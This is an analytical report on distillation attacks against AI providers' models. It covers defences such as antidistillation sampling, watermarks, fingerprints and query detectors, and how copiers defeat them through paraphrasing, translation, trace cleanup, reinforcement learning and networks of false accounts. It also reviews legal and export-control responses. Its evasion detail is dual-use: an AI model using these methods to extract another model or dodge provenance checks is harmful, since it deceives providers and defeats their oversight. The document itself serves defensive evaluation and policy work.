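Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS student's accuracy by 3.5 points and its fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074, but slightly raised the SODA student's accuracy. DOGe slightly improved the QEDKS student. Only trace rewriting lowered accuracy for all three copying methods, and by less than a point each time. A provider that had tested antidistillation sampling only against QEDKS would have overestimated its protection.

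Antidistillation sampling lowered the SeqKD student's accuracy by 0.83 points. Because of the missing scores, we again can't tell whether that was the student's whole gain from copying or only a small part of it.

Chance could also explain most of these differences. The benchmark reports scores of 61.10% and 58.29% for two SeqKD students trained on clean answers with what appears to be the same Llama set-up. The paper doesn't explain this 2.8-point gap, which is larger than eight of the nine effects in the table.

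The choice of tests probably also hides some of the protection. In five of the six, the student writes no answer, and the researchers instead compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. Only the mathematics test requires written working, which is what these defences try to spoil. Mathematics also made up only 6% of the collection from which SeqKD and SODA drew their queries. This may explain why trace rewriting did so little here, although Ma and colleagues had reported large losses in mathematics. A provider that wants to protect mathematical reasoning should use mathematical queries to train the trial copy and mathematical problems to test it.

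### Provenance signals and the value of a clean student

Liu and colleagues also tested three provenance signals, ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity. Marking the answers changed the students' accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and the marks rarely survived training. ADFP detected no signal in the SeqKD and SODA students and almost none in the QEDKS student. GINSEW's score rose clearly for QEDKS, but only to about the level of a SeqKD student trained on unmarked answers.

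The radioactivity test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the student had never trained on marked text. A small value suggests copying.

| Copying method | Student trained on clean answers | Student trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.0000000261 | 0.0000000254 |

The QEDKS student trained on marked answers has a p-value of about one in 39 million, but the student trained on clean answers has almost the same value, so the mark cannot explain the low value. The test's statistical assumptions probably don't hold for the text these students write. An auditor who examined only the student trained on marked answers would have reported that the test worked, and a provider using the test in a dispute could have accused a company that never used its answers.

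DuFFin, which compares a suspect model's answers with the original's on a set of questions, also did badly. The three copied students agreed with the teacher on 25%, 25% and 47% of 508 questions, while four models that the researchers had not trained on the teacher's answers agreed on 28% to 71%. Across the 12 possible pairs of one copied and one uncopied model, the copy had the higher agreement in only two. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the same family as the teacher, agreed most often, so DuFFin may have detected training data and methods that the developer used for both models.

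### Detectors and natural-looking queries

For the benchmark's third main finding, Liu and colleagues tested the query detectors MMD, SEAT and PRADA on groups of 50 queries. Twenty groups came from each copying method and four came from honest users.

| Detector | SeqKD groups flagged | QEDKS groups flagged | Honest groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
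| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

In the tests by Liu, Guo and Dong, MMD had caught every window that contained only copying queries, but those windows held 1,500 queries. Group size does not fully explain the difference, because MMD also caught every QEDKS group of 50. QEDKS produced nearly all its questions from templates and follow-ups, while SeqKD used existing questions, 80% of them from real users' chats. Detectors of this kind may therefore miss a copier who sends other people's ordinary questions.

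Four honest groups are far too few to measure the rate of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest groups would still have a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of flagging none of the four. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one honest group in 1,000, a provider needs to test about 3,000 honest groups and get no false alarms.

### Rewriting protected answers

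A copier who suspects a hidden mark may reword the answers before training. Liu and colleagues tested this by rewording answers with a paraphrasing program and by machine-translating them into French and back, then training a new SeqKD student on each version. The table gives accuracy in percent, with fidelity in brackets. The comparable student trained on clean answers scored 58.29 (0.374).

| Mark in the answers | Marked answers | Paraphrased | Translated and back |
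|---|---|---|---|
| ADFP | 60.29 (0.325) | 56.67 (0.140) | 48.86 (0.035) |
| GINSEW | 56.31 (0.376) | 56.17 (0.167) | 51.11 (0.047) |
| Radioactivity | 58.05 (0.377) | 56.05 (0.173) | 48.62 (0.088) |

Translation lowered the students' accuracy by between 5 and 11 points, while paraphrasing lowered it by at most 3.6. Both reduced fidelity by more than half, though that may not matter to a copier who only wants a capable model.

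None of the three marks worked reliably even before rewriting, so the benchmark can't show whether rewriting defeats a working mark. Radioactivity's p-value for the student trained on marked answers was 0.309, which is already too high to be evidence of copying. It rose to 0.528 after paraphrasing and 0.797 after translation.

Rewriting the answers may also harm a real copier's student model less than these figures suggest. In Jiang's test, a general language model reworded the answers and the student's scores hardly changed. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with the best rewriting model a copier could plausibly use.

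### The distillation game

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, describe copying as a contest between two players. The provider moves first. It starts with a model that gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability π_ref(y|x) and releases an altered version, π_rel. The copier then decides which of the released answers to emphasise in training, which gives a third distribution, π_eff. A function v(x, y) measures how much an answer helps the student. The provider tries to make the average value as low as possible, and the copier tries to make it as high as possible:

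min over π_rel, max over π_eff, of E[v(x, y)]

The provider can't change its answers too much without driving away customers, and the copier can only choose among answers it has received. The researchers limit both the provider's changes and the copier's choices using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Their main theoretical result gives each player's best response when the other's choice is fixed:

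π_eff(y|x) ∝ π_rel(y|x) · e^(ηv(x,y))

π_rel(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(−λv(x,y))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and η and λ set how strongly each player reacts. The provider makes useful answers rarer, and the copier gives more weight to those that remain.

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, one with value 1 and the other with value 0. If λ is 1, the provider reduces the useful answer's share from 50% to 27%. A copier with η = 1 then multiplies the useful answer's weight by e, about 2.7, which brings its share back to 50%. In general, the two factors cancel when η equals λ and both players agree on what is useful. The copier still has fewer useful answers to learn from and may need to send more queries.

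The formula for the provider also explains antidistillation sampling, which estimates *v* from the effect of each token on a small proxy model. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper estimate, the difference between the log-probabilities that the teacher and the proxy give an answer. Substituting this into the formula gives a defence they call Product-of-Experts (PoE):

π_rel ∝ π_ref^(1−λ) · π_proxy^λ

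PoE makes an answer less likely if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the proxy does, since such answers may show skills the proxy lacks.

The researchers tested both defences with the models Savani and colleagues had used, on the school word problems of GSM8K and the harder problems of MATH. Their adaptive copier adapted only by giving more weight to the traces it judged most useful, and it sent no extra queries. The table shows accuracy in percent and the time the teacher took to generate its answers.

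| Test and defence | Teacher | Student of ordinary copier | Student of adaptive copier | Teacher's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, PoE | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, PoE | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

Reweighting made almost no difference on undefended answers, so its benefit came from recovering what the defences had removed. The researchers also reported the student's score before copying, 0.76% on GSM8K, which makes it possible to calculate how much of the gain antidistillation sampling removed:

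Ordinary copier: (57 − 34) / (57 − 0.76) ≈ 41%

Adaptive copier: (57 − 52) / (57 − 0.76) ≈ 9%

The defence removed about a tenth of what the copier gained, but it lowered the accuracy of the provider's model by five points and nearly tripled its generation time.

Allouah and colleagues also measured whether customers could still follow the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the traces from 1 to 5 and gave more high scores to traces from PoE than to those from antidistillation sampling. On a sample of 30 traces, its grades differed from a person's by 0.4 points on average. Grading with another model is practical for thousands of traces, provided that people check a sample of the grades in this way.

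### Clean-up and further training

A copier can weaken a defence with even less effort than reweighting takes. Libon and colleagues repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same 5,231 prompts and no extra queries, but deleted the repetitive passages from the traces before training the student. This alone significantly improved the student. They also warn that one extra API feature can change the result, so a provider should repeat its tests whenever it adds one.

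A copier may also continue training with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. All three weakened the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with one trained on clean answers and did better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, which also made the teacher nearly useless to customers.

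The same study found that summaries of reasoning protect less than they seem to. After reinforcement learning, students trained with the help of summaries and final answers did about as well as students trained on the full traces. A test that stopped after the first round of training would not have shown this.

### How far the tests are from real campaigns

The lifecycle benchmark tested budgets of at most 10,000 queries. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba, about 15,000 times as many, and at its peak that campaign would have sent 10,000 in five minutes. The student models in all of these experiments had at most eight billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 350 times that number.

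The tasks in these experiments are also much shorter than the work that copiers have targeted. MiniMax, for instance, concentrated on agentic coding, and none of the experiments trained a student on long coding sessions. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* argues that its findings should carry over to agents, because they also reveal summaries and intermediate results, but did not test this.

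It is hard to say whether real campaigns would make the defences look better or worse. More marked text in the training data should make a provenance signal easier to find, and more queries give a detector more data. But a large company can combine answers from several teachers, filter them carefully and spend far more on reinforcement learning.

A provider can narrow the gap with its own resources. It could use one of its older mid-sized models as the student, collect a million answers without paying retail prices, and test on long programming tasks. If a defence removes 40% of the gain for a student with three billion parameters, 20% at 30 billion and 10% at 300 billion, the provider shouldn't rely on it against an even larger student. Outside auditors would probably need the provider to supply the answers and computing power.

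### What a credible claim of protection must report

- The copier's total queries, different prompts and API features, along with the student model and the skills the provider wants to protect.
- The student's score before copying, after training on clean answers and after training on protected answers, with the share of the gain that the defence removed.
- Capability and fidelity as separate results, with a score for each task as well as the average.
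- The loss to honest customers in accuracy, readable reasoning, speed and price, measured at the same strength of defence as the protection.
- Results for at least one copying method that uses existing questions and one that generates its own.
- Results against copiers who clean, select or reword the answers and who continue with reinforcement learning, with the same treatment applied to clean answers.
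- For a detector, the share of copying and honest traffic it flagged, the number of queries in each group, and the number of honest groups tested.
- For a provenance signal, its score on students trained on clean answers and on unrelated models, including models from the teacher's own family.
- The number of repeated runs and the spread between them.
- The largest student, query budget and task length tested, and whether protection weakened as each of them increased.
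- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether outsiders can get the prompts, answers and code to repeat it.

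## Proving that a model was copied and acting on it

A provider that suspects a finished model is a copy can test it for a provenance signal, such as a watermark, or for a fingerprint, meaning behaviors it shares with the original that an unrelated model would be unlikely to have. Both tests give a probability, and either can implicate an innocent company if the provider runs it carelessly.

### How a watermark yields a p-value

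A common watermark for text changes how the model chooses tokens. Before the model writes each token, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a random part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as "green", and slightly raises the scores of those tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find that they make up more than a quarter of the text.

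In 2024, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the same green tokens, which they called radioactivity. When they could run the student's weights, they detected it with a p-value below one in 100,000 even if only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. Later schemes, including ReasMark (2026), also plant a signal and look for it later.

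To test a suspect model, the provider has it write a large amount of text and counts the green tokens. If *T* is the number of tokens, *G* the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary, then

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the count of green tokens lies above what chance would produce. The p-value is the chance that an unmarked model would reach a z at least this high. Suppose γ is 25% and 27% of the suspect model's tokens are green.

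| Tokens tested | Green tokens expected | Green tokens found | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 270 | 1.46 | 0.07 |
| 3,000 | 750 | 810 | 2.53 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,700 | 4.62 | 0.000002 |

The preference is the same in each row, but distinguishing it from luck takes thousands of tokens. The last p-value means that an unmarked model would produce such a result about twice in a million tests, not that the company has a two-in-a-million chance of being innocent. A provider that tests 200 unrelated models and accuses the company behind each one with a p-value below 1% will accuse two innocent companies on average.

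The formula also assumes that every token is a separate piece of evidence. If the suspect model repeats each phrase four times, the 10,000 tokens contain only 2,500 independent choices, so z falls to 2.31 and the p-value rises to 1%. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of tokens only once. This kind of dependence may explain why one student model in the lifecycle benchmark appeared marked even though it was trained on clean answers.

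A provider can guard against this by scoring the same text with, say, 999 random keys that it has never used. If *k* of them score at least as high as the real key, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / 1,000

A clean model's text should not systematically match the real key better than other keys, however repetitive it is. The lowest p-value this test can give is 0.001, but adding more keys lowers that limit and requires no new text from the suspect model.

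Even a sound result shows only that marked text entered the training data. Customers will post some of the provider's answers online, and a company that collects web pages may train on them unknowingly. If the provider marks every customer's answers with the same key, a match on that key can't rule this out. The provider can instead give each suspicious group of accounts its own key. A match then connects the model to those accounts, and payment details and other account metadata may connect the accounts to a company. With 1,000 keys, the provider should require a p-value below 0.00001 for each, which keeps the chance of any false match at about 1%.

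### Removing the mark

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a copier could keep the teacher's skills without the mark. Some of their methods reword the teacher's answers before the student trains on them, and another counteracts the mark while the trained student is writing. The more targeted rewording method and the method used during writing both removed the inherited marks completely, and the latter also preserved most of what the student had learned.

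A negative test is therefore weak evidence that no copying took place. But a correction applied as the model generates text protects a copier only while the copier controls how the model runs. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so a provider can download them and test the models without the correction.

### Fingerprints and false claims of ownership

A fingerprint requires no preparation, so a provider can use it against models trained before the provider had a watermark. The provider collects questions to which its own model gives unusual answers, particularly unusual mistakes, and counts how often the suspect model gives the same answers.

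The p-value depends on how often unrelated models also repeat the original's odd answers. Suppose the suspect repeats 45% of them, while 19 unrelated models repeat between 10% and 30%. The suspect ranks first of 20, and an unrelated model would do so by chance one time in 20, so the p-value is 5%. Asking more questions makes each percentage more precise but doesn't lower this p-value. Lowering it would require more unrelated models, and a provider would struggle to find even 100 of similar ability whose training history it knows. The comparison models should include some from the original's own family, since the DuFFin fingerprint often matched these better than real copies.

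The provider also has an interest in the result. Many ownership tests let the accuser supply the questions, and *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how a dishonest accuser can exploit this. The researchers searched for inputs altered to push many independently trained models towards the same wrong answer, and presented these as the fingerprint. Their false claims succeeded against every scheme that followed the usual procedure, and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. Registering the questions in advance did not solve the problem, because such inputs often work on models the accuser has never seen.

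These tests involved image classifiers, but a language-model provider could cheat in the same way by trying thousands of questions and keeping only those where the suspect model's answers happen to match its own model's. A court or government should therefore have a neutral examiner choose the questions, or at least try the provider's questions on unrelated models first. If the evidence is a watermark, the provider could deposit the watermark's key with the examiner before the suspect model comes out.

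### Models that call themselves Claude or GPT

A model's claim to be Claude or GPT, like those Greenblatt found from Kimi K3, doesn't show how the name entered the training data, although people often cite such claims as proof of copying. Web pages and public datasets contain many conversations in which an assistant gives its name. A developer may also have trained on another model's answers, so the name can pass from Claude to a second model and then to a third whose developer never queried Claude.

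The name is also one of the easiest things to remove. A careful copier can search its training data for "Claude" and "Anthropic" and delete or replace them, so this test mostly catches careless companies. A positive result is a reason to run a better test.

### Banning accounts and warning other companies

Banning an account requires the least proof, because a provider's terms usually let it close accounts that break its rules. But it also achieves the least. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. The provider should save the relevant logs before a ban, because a lawsuit can begin long after a 30-day retention period ends. It should also tell the customer clearly that its permission to use the service has ended, which may matter in court.

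The provider can then give cloud platforms and other developers indicators of the campaign, such as network addresses, payment patterns and prompt templates. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already do this through the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that they shared little because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

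Their concern is reasonable, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing on whom to serve, and three leading providers that all refuse the same customer could look like a cartel. Just Security argues that narrow sharing of security information would probably be upheld in court, where a judge would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. Company lawyers would still have to examine each case, which is slow when a copier can replace its accounts in hours.

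The US government solved a similar problem for cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that competition law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and Congress enacted an exemption the following year. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote both *Just Security* articles, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation. The 2015 exemption could serve as a model, but Congress had extended it only until September 30, 2026, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a separate attempt to change the law that September.

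Companies can reduce the risk by sharing indicators and leaving each recipient to investigate and decide for itself. This also protects honest customers. If the companies all enforced a shared list of banned customers, one provider's mistake would cut a customer off from every leading model.

### Contract and copyright claims

The most obvious lawsuit is for breach of contract, since the leading providers' terms forbid using answers to train competing models. But the terms bind whoever opened the account, which may be a reseller proxy or an invented person, and the company that trained the model may never have agreed to them. SenseTime, for example, allegedly bought its Claude transcripts from data vendors. The provider must also prove a loss even though the copier paid for the answers, and a judgment is worth little against a company with no assets within the court's reach. Contract claims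 therefore work better against domestic rivals and resellers than against the companies that Anthropic accused.

Copyright is poorly suited to dealing with distillation, according to Sokhansanj. It could protect a model's software code, but distillation doesn't copy the code. The copier takes the model's answers, and US law protects AI-generated text only if a person contributed enough of the authorship. Patents don't help either, because training on a model's answers does not by itself use a patented method.

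### Why trade secret claims are weak

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. A model's weights and training methods can qualify, but Sokhansanj argues that its answers generally don't, because the provider gives them to anyone with an account.

The best counterargument is that a copier with thousands of false accounts can learn more about a model than any ordinary customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed over the mass collection of insurance quotes from a public website, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sokhansanj considers this the outer limit of the law. The quotes came from a proprietary database, and the case also involved allegations of copied code. In a later lawsuit, the plaintiff claimed that tricking a model into revealing hidden information was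 trade secret theft, but the parties settled before the court decided whether it was.

Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if copiers obtained full reasoning traces or token probabilities that the provider keeps private, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. That part of the argument now looks less secure because the campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models came later that month, though a legal claim would need proof that some of those requests succeeded. A provider that hides its traces has a better argument that they are secret than one that shows them to every customer, so hiding them has some legal value as well as making copying harder.

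### Suing over access

A provider may do better to sue over how the copier gained access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, allows civil claims and prosecutions for unauthorised access to a computer. Breaking the terms of service is generally not enough. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the law covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not people who misuse information they were allowed to see.

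A copier that returns under a false identity after a ban is in a weaker legal position than a customer who only breaks the terms. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to extract records from a public state website. Using stolen API keys seems closest to that case, while using an account that someone willingly opened with their own documents and then sold is less similar.

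This claim also avoids the hardest technical question, which is proving that a particular model learned from the provider's answers. The provider has to show who evaded its controls, and it can do that with account logs. But the claim has the same practical limit as a contract claim, because criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce under any law, as Just Security notes.

### NSTM-4

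Because lawsuits have little reach abroad, providers have asked the US government for help. The government's first formal response was NSTM-4, a memorandum Kratsios sent to federal agencies on April 23, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments: to tell AI companies which actors are copying their models and how, to help companies coordinate, to develop best practices with them, and to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

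The first three are defensive, and the NSA, CISA and FBI carried out part of them in their September advisory. The fourth commits the government only to considering penalties. The memorandum was more measured than much of the political debate, since it acknowledged that copied models perform comparably to the originals only on selected tests. The day after its release, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

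### The Theft Act

Congress considered a stronger measure, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities, without permission, to build or improve another model. The copier must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid such training.

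The third condition makes the definition very broad. It could cover a foreign university that opens an account under its real name and trains a small model on the answers, if the terms forbid such training. The bill's penalties apply only to foreign people and companies, so xAI's admitted use of OpenAI's answers would not lead to a penalty.

The bill lets the government infer a customer's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of its queries, their focus on particular skills, coordination between accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Honest customers can show much the same signs, and the definition doesn't require a watermark, fingerprint or any other test of the finished model. The match with a development schedule is more specific, and Anthropic used this kind of evidence against MiniMax.

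In June, Huizenga offered a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities had copied American models or run networks of false accounts, and would require a public list of attackers. The President could freeze the property of the entities the department identified, but would not have to. Just Security favours this discretion because a threat the President can withdraw gives the US something to bargain with.

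The revised text also requires a committee of officials to vote, within 210 days of enactment, on adding attackers to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. As worded, this vote covers only attacks that happen after the first assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover only 30 days of new copying and would leave out the campaigns of 2024 to 2026. The government could still list the companies behind those campaigns under its existing powers.

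The Theft Act had not become law by early December 2026, and its prospects looked poor. Its supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, named three measures that congressional leaders had agreed to include, all of them about chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, listed four proposals under discussion, none of them the Theft Act. The defence bill's final text was still unpublished, so the Act could still be included. Otherwise the Act will expire when the new Congress begins in January, and its sponsors will have to start again.

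The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on October 22, is a milder bill that would impose no penalties. It would have NIST agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. The bill sets no deadline for writing the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### The case for the Entity List

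IAPS proposes that officials consider putting the companies behind unauthorised distillation on the Entity List, which the government can do without a new law. Suppliers would then need a licence to sell those companies advanced chips and other controlled goods, with a presumption that officials would refuse it.

IAPS argues that copiers knew they were breaking the terms and carried on because the expected penalty was trivial compared with the value of the answers. A listing would raise that penalty and warn cloud companies and chip distributors about doing business with the copier. The standard of proof is fairly low. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens US national security or foreign policy, and wouldn't have to settle whether an answer is a trade secret. IAPS also suggests sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual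 Property Act, but these require trade secret theft, and IAPS acknowledges that treating model answers as trade secrets would be new.

Just Security proposes three steps, starting with listing the AI companies. If copying continued, the President could bar American cloud companies from renting computing power for training to the listed companies, and impose sanctions on the proxy operators and individual staff involved. The last step would be to freeze the AI companies' own assets. Each step would come with stated conditions for reversing it, such as closing the networks of false accounts.

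By early December 2026, the US had not publicly listed any company for distillation. The closest case was DeepSeek. An interagency panel had approved listing it and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The panel approved listing DeepSeek because of its support for China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). The panel decided in 2025, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026), so it cannot have relied on Anthropic's 2026 disclosures.

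On November 23, the Commerce Department listed a Singapore unit of Alibaba and six other companies in Southeast Asia. The stated reason was the risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips. The listing could easily be mistaken for a response to the largest copying campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

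Zhipu's case is a rough test of whether listing deters copying. The US listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic reports that Zhipu was still training on Claude's answers in mid-2026. The case therefore gives no support to the idea that listing alone is enough. However, a company already on the list may feel it has little left to lose, and one listed specifically for copying might behave differently if it could get off the list by stopping. Listing also doesn't block queries; it mainly restricts the chips a copier needs to train its student. Just Security describes Chinese companies getting round this by renting computing power abroad or setting up new subsidiaries within weeks.

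### Retaliation and the providers' own training data

China could retaliate against sanctions. American AI companies sell little there, so Just Security expects Beijing to restrict exports of critical minerals instead. The US has almost no capacity of its own to separate heavy rare earths. The administration's decision on DeepSeek suggests that such concerns already influence its choices. Sanctions would also burden American companies. Cloud companies would have to screen more customers, and firms that had built products on Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could keep using them.

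The evidence may also be too weak to justify these drawbacks. Sokhansanj argues that nobody yet knows how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities, and proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study this before Congress adopts stronger measures. Just Security favours acting sooner but agrees that the public record doesn't show how much any one company depends on copying. Sanctions for fraud and evasion could rest on account evidence alone, but those justified by harm from the copied model should come only after there is evidence of that harm.

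Critics also accuse the providers of hypocrisy, because the providers trained their own models on material from the internet, often without permission, and copyright owners are suing them for it. After Anthropic's February disclosure, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the copiers used thousands of fraudulent accounts, that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities from China's military.

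This is a good argument for acting against false accounts, but it doesn't show that a provider should own what its model writes. Sokhansanj points out that AI companies have benefited from published research, open-source software and their users' data, and warns that new rights over their models' answers would let them learn from everyone while stopping others from learning from them. A provider's complaint is therefore most convincing when it concerns deception, such as using false identities or stolen credentials, or returning after a ban.

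## Access rules by country, ownership and nationality in practice

AI providers were restricting access by country before anyone had published figures on copying. OpenAI and Anthropic each list the countries they serve, and people elsewhere are not allowed to open an account. RTÉ reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had already barred companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from buying its commercial services before it tightened its rules that month. OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, which encouraged Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to develop their own models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

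### Anthropic's ownership rule

A Chinese company can get around a list of supported countries by registering a subsidiary in one of them and opening an account there. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times pointed to a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore that Chinese companies used to get American technology.

Anthropic tried to close this gap by changing its terms, as announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It barred any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were already ineligible in China, so the change mainly affected their foreign subsidiaries.

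Ownership and control can differ even without a chain of subsidiaries. Suppose three Chinese companies each own 20% of a firm in Singapore. None controls it alone, but together they own 60%, which is over the threshold. If one Chinese company instead owns 40% of the shares but has 60% of the votes, the firm is under the threshold but still subject to Chinese control. The 50% clause of 2025 mentioned only companies as owners. The November 2026 update also covers people, so it would exclude a Singapore start-up whose majority owner is a founder living in Shanghai.

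Anthropic mainly argued that China can legally compel companies under its control to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, even when they operate abroad. It added that such companies could use Claude to build military applications or distil it to develop their own models. The rule also excludes Chinese-owned companies that are unlikely to train a rival model, such as a hotel chain in Thailand. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it would check who owns a customer.

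### Four tests of belonging to a country

A provider can link a customer to a country by location, incorporation, ownership or nationality, and the results can conflict. For example, a Chinese citizen working in Toronto for the Canadian subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Canadian by location and incorporation but Chinese by ownership and nationality. The table shows what each test requires and how it can go wrong when a provider uses it to keep out Chinese actors who copy models.

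| Test | Evidence needed | Honest customer excluded | Copier missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location: where the user is | Network address, phone number, billing address | A German engineer on a business trip to Shanghai | One who queries through a reseller proxy abroad |
| Incorporation: where the company is registered | Registration number and an entry in a public register | The Shanghai subsidiary of a French manufacturer | One who has just registered a company in Singapore |
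| Ownership: who owns or controls the company | Shareholdings and voting rights, up to the final owner | A Chinese-owned hotel chain in Thailand | One who hides behind a nominee shareholder |
| Nationality: the user's citizenship | A passport or similar document from every user | A Chinese doctoral student at a Canadian university | One who pays local citizens to open accounts |

Location takes the least effort to check because software can do it for every request, but it is the easiest to disguise. A provider can usually check just once where an organisation is incorporated. Ownership takes more work to check and can change whenever someone sells shares.

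Nationality is the hardest test to apply to business customers because the provider must check each employee. Anthropic's partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, covers 50,000 employees in 56 countries. Checking Tata's ownership requires one investigation, but checking nationality would require documents for all 50,000 employees. Nationality is even harder to check when a customer builds an app on the model, because the app's users may have no account with the provider.

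### The order of June 12, 2026

Three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic urgently had to consider its users' nationality. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, it received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring an individual licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

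The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost permission to use the models the company had built.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment about specific business partners, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreigner in the world.

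The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds for the controls. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power under the 2018 Act.

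Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend to access through an API. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over remote access and would hardly be necessary if Commerce already had it. Mayer Brown accepts that Commerce had some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported hacking skills, but found no precedent for using those provisions against foreigners regardless of their country.

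### The stated reasons

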